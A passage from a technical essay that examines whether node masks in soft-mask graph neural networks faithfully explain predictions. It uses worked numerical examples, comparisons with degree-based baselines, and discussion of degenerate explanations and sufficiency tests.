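A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) describes a sum over neighbours as their average multiplied by the degree. Each layer multiplies by the degree again, so its effect grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper proposes multiplying by a logarithm of the degree instead.

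The table shows how a mask can affect this growth in a graph where a hub is linked to 100 leaves, every node has the feature 1, and each layer does the plain addition used in the earlier examples. In the right half, the hub has a mask of 0.01 in layer 1 and all other masks are 1.

| | Hub, no masks | Each leaf, no masks | Sum, no masks | Hub, masked in layer 1 | Each leaf, hub masked | Sum, hub masked |
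|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 101 | 2 | 301 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 102 |
| Layer 2 | 301 | 103 | 10,601 | 102 | 2.02 | 304 |
| Layer 3 | 10,601 | 404 | 51,001 | 304 | 104 | 10,707 |
| Layer 4 | 51,001 | 11,005 | 1,151,501 | 10,707 | 408 | 51,511 |

Without masks, the hub supplies a third of the total after one layer, although it is only one of 101 nodes. The low mask reduces its contribution to exactly that of a leaf and makes the final sum about 22 times smaller. The learned matrix in each layer could shrink all the states together, but unlike the mask, it can't scale each node separately. A picture of these masks would show a pale hub in layer 1 and a dark one afterwards. That resembles the published Reddit pattern, but here the masks only limit the size of the numbers.

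Yang and colleagues give this explanation for COLLAB. They do not discuss whether it might also apply to the Reddit graphs, which the same layer processes with the same kind of sum. In both collections, a node's degree is also its input feature, encoded as a *one-hot* vector, which has a 1 in the position for that degree and zeros elsewhere. The mask generator in layer 1 therefore receives each node's degree directly and can learn a different response to each value.

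Root nodes also tend to have many neighbours on Reddit. *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (2018), which analyses more than 150 million posts, finds that a discussion's root post has a much higher degree on average than the comments below it. The nodes in that study are posts and comments, while the benchmark's nodes are users, so the match is not exact. But a user who starts a popular thread and answers the replies is likely to be a hub in the benchmark's graphs as well.

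The degree explanation is weak on timing. The final sum in the example is 51,511 whether the hub has its mask of 0.01 in layer 1 or layer 4, so limiting the size of the numbers doesn't explain why the low weights come first. The input encoding may explain it, since the degree is easiest to read in layer 1, before the states mix information from larger neighbourhoods. That would also fit the fading differences in later layers. The hierarchy explanation needs no such addition, because it already predicts low root weights early and higher ones later.

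Degree alone would not explain the pictures if the pale middle contains many users with few links. The generator also uses the states of a node's neighbours, so it could lower the mask of every node next to a hub, but many of the leaf nodes are next to a hub too. A plot of weight against degree would be a start, but separating the explanations would require graphs in which some root nodes have few neighbours and some leaf nodes have many.

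On the published evidence, degree explains the COLLAB weights well and may well explain the Reddit weights too. The two explanations can both be true, for instance if the network has learned to use degree as a sign of which nodes connect the parts.

### What the accuracy results can settle

Yang and colleagues report that at least one variant of the soft-mask network was among the top two methods on nine of ten graph-classification collections. On QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules, the network had the lowest error for 7 of 12 predicted properties. We would expect high accuracy if the pictures showed a network that captures hierarchy, but a network can also classify graphs accurately in other ways.

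One of them uses hardly anything except degrees. *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification* (Cai and Wang, 2018) describes each node by five numbers: its degree and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbours' degrees. It summarises how each number is distributed over the graph and passes the result to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network. The table compares this method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the basic soft-mask network and two other graph neural networks: GIN, the sum-based network of Xu and colleagues, and DiffPool, which merges nodes into clusters.

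| | Soft-mask network | GIN | DiffPool | Degree statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY (2 classes) | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 92.4 ± 2.5 | – | 92.1 |
| REDDIT-5K (5 classes) | 57.3 ± 2.1 | 57.5 ± 1.5 | – | 55.9 |
| REDDIT-12K (11 classes) | 51.2 ± 1.4 | – | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| COLLAB (3 classes) | 83.2 ± 1.6 | 80.2 ± 1.9 | 75.5 | 78.1 |

On REDDIT-BINARY, the soft-mask network is half a point ahead of GIN and less than a point ahead of the degree statistics, and both gaps are well within the spread of its own results. The comparison with GIN is also uneven, because the soft-mask network received the degrees, while Xu and colleagues gave every Reddit node the same feature. Errica and colleagues point out that the published GIN figure is a validation accuracy, measured on the same data used to choose the settings. When they retested GIN on separate data, it scored 87.0% without degrees and 89.9%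 with them. Yang and colleagues say they follow the usual evaluation procedure and cite Xu and colleagues for it, so their figures may be inflated in the same way.

The lead on REDDIT-12K is harder to dismiss. The soft-mask network beats DiffPool by about four points and the degree statistics by more than three, so it seems to pick up something that those statistics miss. But this may not be hierarchy. DiffPool was also designed to learn hierarchical representations, and it does slightly worse than the degree statistics. The soft-mask network's lead over those statistics is even larger on COLLAB, where Yang and colleagues do not claim to see weight moving from leaves to root.

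Other experiments bear on how much hierarchy these tasks require. Errica and colleagues tested a baseline that takes no edges as input. It transforms each node's features, adds up the results and classifies the sum. On REDDIT-BINARY it reached 72.1% when all nodes had the same feature and 82.2% when it received the node degrees. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) trained standard graph neural networks on altered copies of benchmark collections. On both Reddit collections they tested, networks did better when trained on graphs with randomised edges than on the originals. That advantage can't come from the threads' original hierarchy, which the randomisation destroys. On COLLAB and NCI1 the original graphs gave the best results. The Reddit results make it doubtful that a soft-mask network needs the hierarchy in those threads, though it might still use it.

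Yang and colleagues also find that the soft-mask network fits its training data well on the Reddit collections, while a graph attention network does not. They attribute this to the soft-mask network's ability to skip irrelevant nodes and their edges. They also report that several layers fit the training data better than one on every collection except COLLAB, where both do equally well. The advantage of depth is compatible with the network capturing hierarchy, but each extra layer also brings in information from nodes one step further away, which could help even if the network captures no hierarchy.

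There is a simpler explanation for the failure of graph attention: a weighted average cannot count a node's neighbours. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, tested this on REDDIT-BINARY:

| Version of the attention network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, all nodes with the same feature | 50.0 |
| Original, degrees as features | 76.7 ± 9.9 |
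| 1 added to every attention weight, all nodes with the same feature | 93.1 ± 1.9 |

Adding 1 puts every weight between 1 and 2, so the network can no longer come close to ignoring a neighbour. Its accuracy still rises from chance to about the level of the soft-mask network, because the sum now reflects how many neighbours there are. GIN also has no masks and adds up all neighbours at full weight, and Xu and colleagues report that it fits the Reddit training data almost perfectly.

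The gap between the soft-mask network and graph attention may therefore come from summing instead of averaging, not from skipping nodes. A better comparison would be the soft-mask network with every mask fixed at 1, which would still sum but could not use its masks to skip nodes. Yang and colleagues do not include that version in their accuracy table.

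## Does a weight near zero mean that the node is not used?

If we fix the masks by hand, a first-layer mask of 0 removes a node's features from all later computation. But in a trained soft-mask network, the mask generator also takes those features as input, so the node can still change the prediction through its neighbours' masks.

### A hidden node that decides the output

Take a graph of two linked nodes, a and b. Each node has two features, a type and a signal. Node a has (1, 0) in every graph. Node b has (0, s), where s is 1 in some graphs and 0 in others, and the task is to predict s. Suppose the generator has learned this function:

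$$m_v = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(20 \times \text{type of } v \;+\; 4 \times \text{sum of the neighbours' signals} \;-\; 22\big)$$

With a single layer of plain addition and a sum readout, the network computes the following:

| | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the sigmoid for a | 20 + 4 − 22 = 2 | 20 + 0 − 22 = −2 |
| Mask of a | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Input to the sigmoid for b | −22 | −22 |
| Mask of b | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
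| Readout, type entry | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Readout, signal entry | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

A classifier that checks whether the type entry is above 0.5 predicts s correctly every time. In a picture of the masks, b would be blank in every graph, and a would be dark in some and pale in others. All the information about the label comes from b, because a itself is the same in every graph, but someone looking at the picture would naturally conclude that the network relies on a and ignores b.

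The chain rule separates the two routes by which b's features $x_b$ reach the readout:

$$\frac{d h_G}{d x_b} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial h_G}{\partial x_b}}_{\text{masks held fixed}} + \sum_{u} \frac{\partial h_G}{\partial m_u}\,\frac{\partial m_u}{\partial x_b}$$

The first term covers b's own state and the messages it sends. It contains the factor $m_b$ from the first layer, so it vanishes as that mask approaches 0. The second term covers b's effect on the masks, including those of its neighbours, and doesn't contain this factor. If s could vary continuously, then at s = 0.5 the type entry would change at a rate of 1 through a's mask, while the signal entry would change at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ through b's own messages. A picture of the masks shows how much of b's state and messages gets through, but not how b affects the masks.

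This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that a first-layer weight of 0 keeps a node's attributes out of the final representation. If we used such zeros to find the attributes that matter, as they suggest, we would pick out the useless type and discard the signal, which is the label itself. Their claim is right only in the sense that b's feature vector is missing from the sum.

Lemma 3.1 shows that a masked layer can reproduce the states of any chosen subgraph, but it does not support the claim, because it takes the masks as given. If we hold a's mask at 0.88 and change s from 1 to 0, the type entry stays at 0.88, as the lemma implies. If we let the generator recompute the masks, the entry falls to 0.12. Deleting b also gives 0.12, since a then has no neighbour with a signal. So when s = 1, deleting b changes the network's answer, although b's mask is practically zero in the full graph.

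### How far this can go in the soft-mask network

The two-node generator is not exotic. Yang and colleagues compute the mask of node v in layer k as

$$m_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\, L_1\big(m_v^{(k-1)} h_v^{(k-1)}\big) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{u \in N(v)} L_2\big(m_u^{(k-1)} h_u^{(k-1)}\big) \Big]\Big)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are linear maps plus a constant, and the MLP ends in a sigmoid. With suitable parameters this is exactly the function in the example.

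The formula also limits this route, so a hidden node's features can escape mainly through the first-layer masks of its direct neighbours. The first layer has no earlier masks, so its generator receives every node's features at full strength. From the second layer on, the generator multiplies each node's state by the node's previous mask, although the state has already been multiplied by that mask once. A node with a first-layer mask of 0.01 therefore enters the second layer's generator at about 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of its full strength. Features that escape in the first layer can still travel further, because the neighbours' states depend on those masks.

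A smaller leak remains in later layers. The generator adds the constant in $L_2$ once for each neighbour, including neighbours whose state is zero. The mask it produces can therefore depend on how many neighbours the network has masked out, so a node with 100 masked-out neighbours can get a different mask from a node with 10.

In the Reddit graphs, each node's feature is its degree. A leaf node's first-layer mask can depend on the degree of the hub next to it, even if the hub's own mask is near zero. The states of the leaf parts would then contain information about the root part, so the network would not have encoded the leaf parts separately.

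The model can also recover a hub's degree without the generator. In the earlier example of a hub with 100 leaves and a first-layer mask of 0.01, the hub's state after layer 2 was 102. With 50 leaves it would be 51. The mask hid the hub's feature in layer 1, but that feature was the number of neighbours, which can be recovered by summing over them. Yang and colleagues write that the node representations skip the root part. This is true of the messages that root nodes send in the first layer, but the prediction can still depend on what the root nodes were like.

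Yang and colleagues do not test whether the trained Reddit networks use the generator in this way, but there is some evidence that learned weights in other networks depend on their surroundings. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the changes in edge scores on a second run to the same mechanism. The network computes the scores from node states, which message passing fills with information from nearby nodes, so an edge's score can change when the weights around it change, even if the network's parameters stay the same. The paper finds such shifts in four types of model on synthetic graphs, including a graph attention network trained only on its prediction error, like the soft-mask network. Since the shifts mostly affect unimportant edges, they show that scores respond to their context but not that the scores carry the label.

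### When the choice of nodes carries the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had already found this problem outside graphs. Their paper, *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together: a selector that picks the important features of an input, and a predictor that receives only those features. When one such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. Since one pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, the selector had to have classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

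Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature per input if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features.

Their second result is closer to the two-node example. Some features matter only because they determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a process with eleven features in which the sign of the eleventh determines whether the label depends on features 1 to 8 or on features 4 to 10. The selector can use the eleventh feature to choose the right group and then leave it out of the selection, which scores better on the objective than including it. In their medical example, a blood marker of heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death in patients with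 chest pain. The explanation would show the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood marker. Node b has the same role in the two-node graph, since it determines only how much a counts.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, extended the analysis to self-explaining graph neural networks, which have a built-in explainer. In their terms, an *extractor* selects a subgraph and a *classifier* predicts the label from it. Training adjusts both modules together.

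Their main example uses graphs made of red and blue nodes with random links. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither of which has any links. The following pair of functions classifies every graph correctly:

$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{the green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{the violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

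Here e is the extractor, g is the classifier and R is the selected subgraph. For a graph with 30 red and 40 blue nodes, the explanation is the violet node. All 70 nodes that determined the answer have the lowest possible score. The violet node is in every graph, so its presence is no evidence for either label. Swapping green and violet in both e and g would leave the predictions identical but give opposite explanations, so the explanation is also no evidence that violet is associated with blue.

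Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an *anchor set*: a set of single nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. They call an explanation *degenerate* if it encodes the label but is unrelated to how the model infers it. Their Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- The graph fully determines its label.
- The data have an anchor set.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that each score takes one of only two values, for instance 0 or 1.
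- The extractor selects at least one node.

Under these conditions, some extractor that selects only anchor nodes, together with a suitable classifier, achieves the model's lowest possible expected loss. The reason is easiest to see for SMGNN (a different model from the soft-mask network, despite its name), whose loss includes a penalty proportional to the share of nodes selected. In the graph with 72 nodes, selecting only the violet node adds 1/72 of the maximum penalty, while selecting all the red and blue nodes adds 70/72. Both selections allow perfect classification, so the violet node, which is the degenerate explanation, gives the lower loss. No selection has a smaller penalty, because the theorem excludes empty selections.

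The theorem applies to GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, CAL and SMGNN. All of these models except CAL penalise large selections in some form, but a degenerate explanation minimises CAL's loss too.

Real graphs rarely contain such a pair of nodes, but a second theorem relaxes that condition. The anchors can be subgraphs, and each graph needs to contain only one subgraph from the set assigned to its class. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, selecting them gives a loss no higher than selecting the correct explanation.

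An earlier paper by the same group (Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) suggested a milder problem. It showed that, under ideal conditions, a self-explaining network with a size penalty selects the smallest subgraph that has the same label as the full graph. The proof assumes the classifier applies the true labelling rule to whatever it receives. That rule would label a violet node on its own 0, because it has no blue majority. The 2026 theorem drops this assumption. The classifier trains together with the extractor, so it can learn to treat the violet node as a code for 1.

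Theorem 1 does not cover the soft-mask network, and some of its reasoning does not apply there. Yang and colleagues train on the prediction error alone, which does not reward sparse masks, and their masks are continuous. Their generator also could not have used the green and violet nodes, because a node without neighbours gets its mask from its own features only. Azzolin and colleagues avoid this limitation in their experiments by adding a sum over the whole graph to every node's update.

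In both models, a selector takes the unmasked graph as input and gives each node a score, which a classifier then uses as a weight. The classifier has no biases, and it multiplies each node's state by its score in every layer and again at the readout. A low score therefore limits what the node contributes directly, but it does not show how much the node influenced the scores.

### Testing whether the explanation is complete

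If the prediction depends on nodes outside the explanation, removing some of them should sometimes change it. The *Extension Sufficiency Test* of Azzolin and colleagues searches for such a change. For a graph G with explanation R, it computes

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \,\subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where f is the whole network, including the extractor, and d measures the difference between two outputs. In words, the test keeps the explanation, removes any combination of other nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the output. A large value is bad.

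A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so the test draws 50 at random. For each one, it keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. It rejects the explanation if any of the 50 changes the predicted label or leaves the network close to undecided.

We have to run the extractor again on each reduced graph. In the two-node example, removing b would have no visible effect if we kept a's old mask. With a new mask, the type entry falls from 0.88 to 0.12 when s is 1, and the test rejects the explanation "a".

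Older measures each allow only one kind of change, and the red-blue network shows how an explanation can slip past them. Take a graph with more red nodes than blue ones, for which the network selects the green node:

- One common measure, Fid−, deletes everything outside the explanation. The green node alone has zero red and zero blue nodes, which is a tie, so the network selects green again and the label stays at 0.
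- RFid− removes edges at random. The network counts nodes, so its answer never changes.
- Suf swaps the rest of the graph for the rest of another graph with the same label. That graph also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and again nothing changes.

Checking whether the explanation is *necessary* does not reveal what it leaves out. Without the green node, the graph contains nothing the classifier recognises and the output is 0.5, so the green node appears necessary. By these criteria the explanation is both sufficient and necessary, even though it omits the colours that decide the label.

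Azzolin and colleagues also showed that a developer can make a network display misleading nodes on purpose, usually with little loss of accuracy, and they compared the measures on such networks because they knew those explanations to be wrong. As a control, they used networks whose explanations contained everything relevant. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each measure rejected, as a range over three models, for the red-blue graphs and for images of digits converted to graphs:

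| | Wrong, colours | Wrong, digits | Complete, colours | Complete, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 1 | 1–7 |

A good measure has high values in the first two columns and low values in the last two. Suf does well on the wrong explanations for the digits, but it also rejects many of the complete ones. The Extension Sufficiency Test has the best overall record, but it accepts about half of the wrong explanations for the colour graphs.

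Random sampling probably accounts for many of these misses. Suppose a graph has 42 red and 38 blue nodes. If we keep each node with a probability of one half, blue nodes outnumber red ones in about 29% of draws, so 50 draws will almost certainly include a reversal. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance of a reversal is about one in a million per draw. The explanation is equally wrong in both graphs, but the test will reject it only in the first. Trying every subgraph would lead the test to reject it in both, since one subgraph contains only the green node and a single blue one. With up to 1,000 draws per graph, the rejection rate for one of the models rose to about 65%.

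The test also only removes nodes and edges. In the two-node example with s = 0, neither removing b nor cutting its edge changes a's mask, so the test accepts "a" as the explanation. Discovering that b matters would require changing its signal to 1.

The test can also reject a good explanation, since a graph with half its nodes missing may be unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* also defines sufficiency over the subgraphs that contain the explanation, but it checks whether the label stays the same in a sample of them instead of looking for the worst case. Looking for the worst case makes Azzolin and colleagues' test more sensitive to rare changes and to a single odd subgraph.

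Finally, the test cannot detect redundancy. An explanation that highlights the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing left to remove.

### What ordinary training produces

Theorem 1 proves only that degenerate explanations can be optimal. To test whether they arise without manipulation, Azzolin and colleagues trained three models with their usual loss functions and chose settings that favour small explanations. GSAT treats a node's score as the probability of keeping the node and penalises scores that depart from a preset baseline. SMGNN penalises the total score. DIR, which the theorem does not cover, keeps a fixed percentage of the nodes.

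Azzolin and colleagues used four collections: the colour graphs; MNISTsp, in which each node is a small patch (a *superpixel*) of an image of a handwritten digit; MUTAG, which contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations; and short texts labelled as positive or negative, with one comma and one full stop added to each as unlinked nodes. The table leaves out two cases in which DIR failed to learn the task. The last column describes the runs they illustrate.

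| | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by the test (%) | Nodes typically selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| Colours, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | the violet node, or one blue node |
| Colours, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet, or none |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | single atoms, such as carbon or nitrogen |
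| Molecules, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | single atoms, such as carbon or hydrogen |
| Texts, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | everything |
| Texts, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation and words such as "and" |
| Texts, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

The colour graphs give the clearest evidence against the first premise, because we know what the task requires. No network can tell which colour is more common from one node, yet all three models were almost always right while giving low scores to nearly every red and blue node. In one SMGNN run, the network selected the green and violet nodes when the label was 0 and gave every node a score of zero when the label was 1. Taken literally, the scores in the second case would mean that the network had used no part of the graph.

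On the digits, GSAT highlighted the digit itself, and little outside the highlighted part mattered in the test. SMGNN highlighted patches of background. Azzolin and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate digit patches from background, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GSAT scored 82.5 and SMGNN 43.2. A network can therefore classify digits well whether or not it needs the patches with low scores, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it uses them.

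SMGNN's failure on the digits may be largely due to its settings. Azzolin and colleagues made its two penalties a hundred times as strong as in their standard training, for both the digits and the molecules. The theorem predicts trouble when a model is under strong pressure to select few nodes. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* supports this explanation. It found that increasing SMGNN's size penalty on its synthetic graphs made the scores of the important edges depend on their surroundings. At the strongest setting, accuracy also fell, from around 95–97% to 81%. But a strong penalty can't be the whole explanation, because GSAT had its standard settings on the colours and the molecules, and the test still rejected about 60% of its explanations.

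On the digits and molecules, SMGNN's scores sometimes all collapsed to values near 0, or at least below 0.5, so Azzolin and colleagues stretched them to the range from 0 to 1 before deciding which nodes counted as selected. The classifier had made its predictions using the original small scores. A network can therefore predict accurately even when a picture of its node weights is uniformly pale, and rescaling the colours can give the same picture strong contrasts.

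The molecule results are harder to interpret. Nobody fully knows which atoms determine the label, and Azzolin and colleagues concede that visual inspection can't settle whether these explanations are faithful. A single carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen atom is little evidence of mutagenicity, which makes the selections suspicious. But deleting random atoms can easily make a molecule chemically meaningless, so some of the rejections may be due to unfamiliar inputs.

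GSAT's perfect record on the texts is an example of redundancy, because it gave nearly every word a score close to 1 and its explanation was therefore almost the entire text. SMGNN's low rejection rate is more informative, because SMGNN selected only some of the words, and those words plausibly carry the sentiment. Its explanations left out the relevant nodes on the colours and digits but seem to include them here. Whether relevant nodes are left out depends on the data and the settings, and a user who has only the picture cannot tell whether this has happened.

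These rejection rates would be easier to judge next to a baseline, because if an explanation consists of one or two nodes, the test might also reject most random selections of that size. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, made this kind of comparison for other self-explaining models and older measures. One network classified every graph in a synthetic collection correctly. Deleting the part it gave as its explanation changed 1% of its predictions, whereas deleting a random part of the same size changed 50%. That network compares graphs with learned prototypes, and Christiansen and colleagues suggest that its explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when translated into nodes. The likely cause differs from that in the colour graphs, but this model also depends on nodes outside its own explanation.

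The evidence for the soft-mask network is indirect. The most extreme results above come from networks with a penalty that rewards hiding the relevant nodes, and the soft-mask network has no such penalty. But its generator has the connection that makes hiding possible, and training on prediction error alone does not discourage the use of that connection.

A different design could remove the connection in the first layer. If the generator computed each node's mask from that node's own features only, b could not affect a's mask, and a first-layer mask of 0 would exclude b's features, as Yang and colleagues assumed. But such a generator could not use a node's surroundings to identify it. Azzolin and colleagues encountered this limitation in their 2025 experiments with GISST, a self-explaining model whose extractor they describe as "graph-agnostic". They left GISST out of two synthetic tasks that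 depend on recognising a structure such as a cycle, because it could not extract meaningful explanations for them. On Reddit, the generator's only input would be each user's degree, so it could separate root nodes from leaf nodes only as far as their degrees differ.

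## Does a large weight mean that the node matters to the output?

After a few layers, most of a node's state comes from other nodes. In the earlier graph, a hub is linked to 100 leaves. If every node has a feature of 1, every layer uses plain addition and all masks equal 1, then a leaf's state after one layer is 2, half of which is its own feature. After two layers it is 103, with 2 from the leaf itself, 2 from the hub and 99 from the other leaves. After four layers it is 11,005, of which the leaf's own feature supplies 107 and each of the other leaves supplies 106.

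If a trained network gave this leaf a large weight in layer 4, a picture of the weights would show one dark node at the edge of the graph. But the weight would scale a state to which all 100 leaves contribute almost equally.

Yang and colleagues recognise this when they describe a mask as the weight of a substructure and attribute the similar colours in late layers to overlap. Knyazev and colleagues note in an appendix that attention becomes harder to interpret in deep layers, because each node's state covers a large neighbourhood and its importance stands for that of the whole neighbourhood. They find it more reasonable to compute attention close to the input when the aim is to interpret predictions, although attention in deeper layers receives a stronger signal, which helps performance.

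In the extreme case, the node with the largest weight contributes no information of its own. In the earlier five-node path, only the root node had a mask above zero in the last layer, but its own feature was gone by then. Deleting the node would still change the readout from 12 to 0. A picture of the weights in a late layer can therefore show where the network combines information but not where it came from.

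### Influence runs along paths

A node's feature has to get through every layer to reach the output, so its influence depends on products of weights. Two linked nodes and two layers are enough to show what this does to a picture. Let one node be a leaf and the other a root, let all matrices equal 1, and let the masks shift from leaf to root as in the Reddit pictures:

| | Leaf | Root |
|---|---|---|
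| Mask, layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Mask, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the leaf's feature is x and the root's is y, the states after layer 1 are

$$h_{\text{leaf}} = 0.9\,(x + 0.05y) = 0.9x + 0.045y, \qquad h_{\text{root}} = 0.05\,(y + 0.9x) = 0.045x + 0.05y$$

and the root's final state is

$$0.9\,\big(h_{\text{root}} + 0.1\,h_{\text{leaf}}\big) \approx 0.1215x + 0.049y$$

In the root's state, the leaf's feature counts about 2.5 times as much as the root's own feature. The leaf's final state is about 0.094x + 0.009y, so a sum readout gives 0.216x + 0.058y, in which the leaf's feature counts 3.7 times as much as the root's. Yet in the last picture the root has nine times the leaf's weight. Averaging the weights over the two layers would not help much either, since it gives 0.5 for the leaf and 0.475 for the root.

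We can see why by listing the paths that lead to the root's final state. In each layer, a feature either stays where it is or moves to the other node. Staying costs one mask factor and moving costs two, the sender's and the receiver's:

| Path | Mask factors | Product |
|---|---|---|
| leaf → leaf → root | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| leaf → root → root | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.0405 |
| root → root → root | 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
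| root → leaf → root | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.00405 |

The root's large weight in layer 2 is the last factor in all four products. It amplifies the leaf's feature as much as the root's own, so it is not evidence of which of the two matters more.

For any graph and any number of layers, plain addition gives

$$h_v^{(K)} = \sum_{v_0 \to v_1 \to \cdots \to v_K = v} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k\Big)\, x_{v_0}, \qquad c_k = \begin{cases} m_{v_k}^{(k)} & \text{if } v_k = v_{k-1} \\[2pt] m_{v_{k-1}}^{(k)}\, m_{v_k}^{(k)} & \text{if } v_k \text{ is a neighbour of } v_{k-1} \end{cases}$$

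Every path that starts at a node contains that node's first-layer mask, so a small first-layer mask weakens all the direct routes from the node's feature to the output. The feature can still affect the output indirectly, through the mask generator. A large first-layer mask doesn't guarantee that the node matters to the output, because later masks can still block the direct routes.

The formula also adds up paths, and their number depends on the graph. If the hub with 100 leaves has the same masks as above (0.9 and then 0.1 for each leaf, 0.05 and then 0.9 for the hub), the sum readout is 1.35 times the hub's feature plus about 0.62 times the feature of each leaf. A single leaf now counts less than half as much as the hub, although with two nodes it counted 3.7 times as much, because the hub's feature can now travel through 100 neighbours. All the leaves together still far outweigh the hub,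 at about 62 to 1.35.

The output could therefore depend mostly on the features of the leaf nodes, even though the root part darkens in the Reddit pictures. That would fit Yang and colleagues' own account, in which root nodes combine what the network has encoded in the leaf parts, but not the simpler reading that the root part is what matters in the end. We cannot tell from the pictures which nodes dominate, even approximately, unless we also trace the paths.

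In a trained network, each step also multiplies the vector by the part of W for a node's own state or the part for its neighbours, and ReLU sets some entries to zero. A sum over paths is still exact for any given graph if we hold the ReLU masks fixed, because the layers have no biases and ReLU leaves the other entries unchanged. But the number of paths can be very large. The hub graph with four layers has 1,151,501, which is why the unmasked sum in the earlier table had that value.

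Some explanation methods score paths directly. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that passes relevance back from the output through the layers and scores each *walk*, a sequence of nodes linked from layer to layer. This retains the order in which information moves. Colouring the nodes by relevance requires adding up the scores of many walks, which can make a node that supplies information look the same as one that only relays it.

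### The vector that the weight multiplies

A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) uses this example to warn against interpreting attention weights without considering the lengths of the vectors they multiply.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention units each. An attention unit multiplies each vector f(x) by an attention weight α and adds up the results. For every pair of words, they compared α with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖. BERT puts large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, but the marker's vectors f(x) are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (the rank correlation is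 −0.69). The marker therefore contributes little to the sum, although a map of the weights would make it look like one of the most important parts of the input.

In BERT, more frequent words had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words almost entirely through vector length, which the weights don't show. In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words with their translations more accurately using the lengths of the weighted vectors than using the weights alone.

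Kobayashi and colleagues' results fit the idea that an attention unit puts its weight on the separator when nothing in the text is useful to it, since its weights must add up to a fixed total. Soft masks have no fixed total, so this cause of the separator pattern doesn't apply to them. But the states they multiply can differ in length, so a node with a large weight may still contribute little to the output.

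On COLLAB we have reason to expect the opposite combination, small weights on long vectors. Yang and colleagues say that low masks there restrain the fast-growing states of nodes with many neighbours. How much such a mask reduces a node's influence depends on how long the node's state would have been without the mask. In the hub graph, suppose all masks are 1 except the hub's mask in layer 4, which is 0.1. The hub's final state is then 5,100 and each leaf's is 1,464, so the hub contributes 3.5 times as much to the readout as a leaf does, even though its weight is a tenth of the leaf's.

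On Reddit every node starts with a vector of length 1, because the features are one-hot encodings of degree. The lengths are no longer equal after the first layer. The matrix W has a separate column for each degree, and training can make some columns longer than others. The neighbour sums also grow with the number of neighbours. Yang and colleagues draw the masks but not the lengths of the states.

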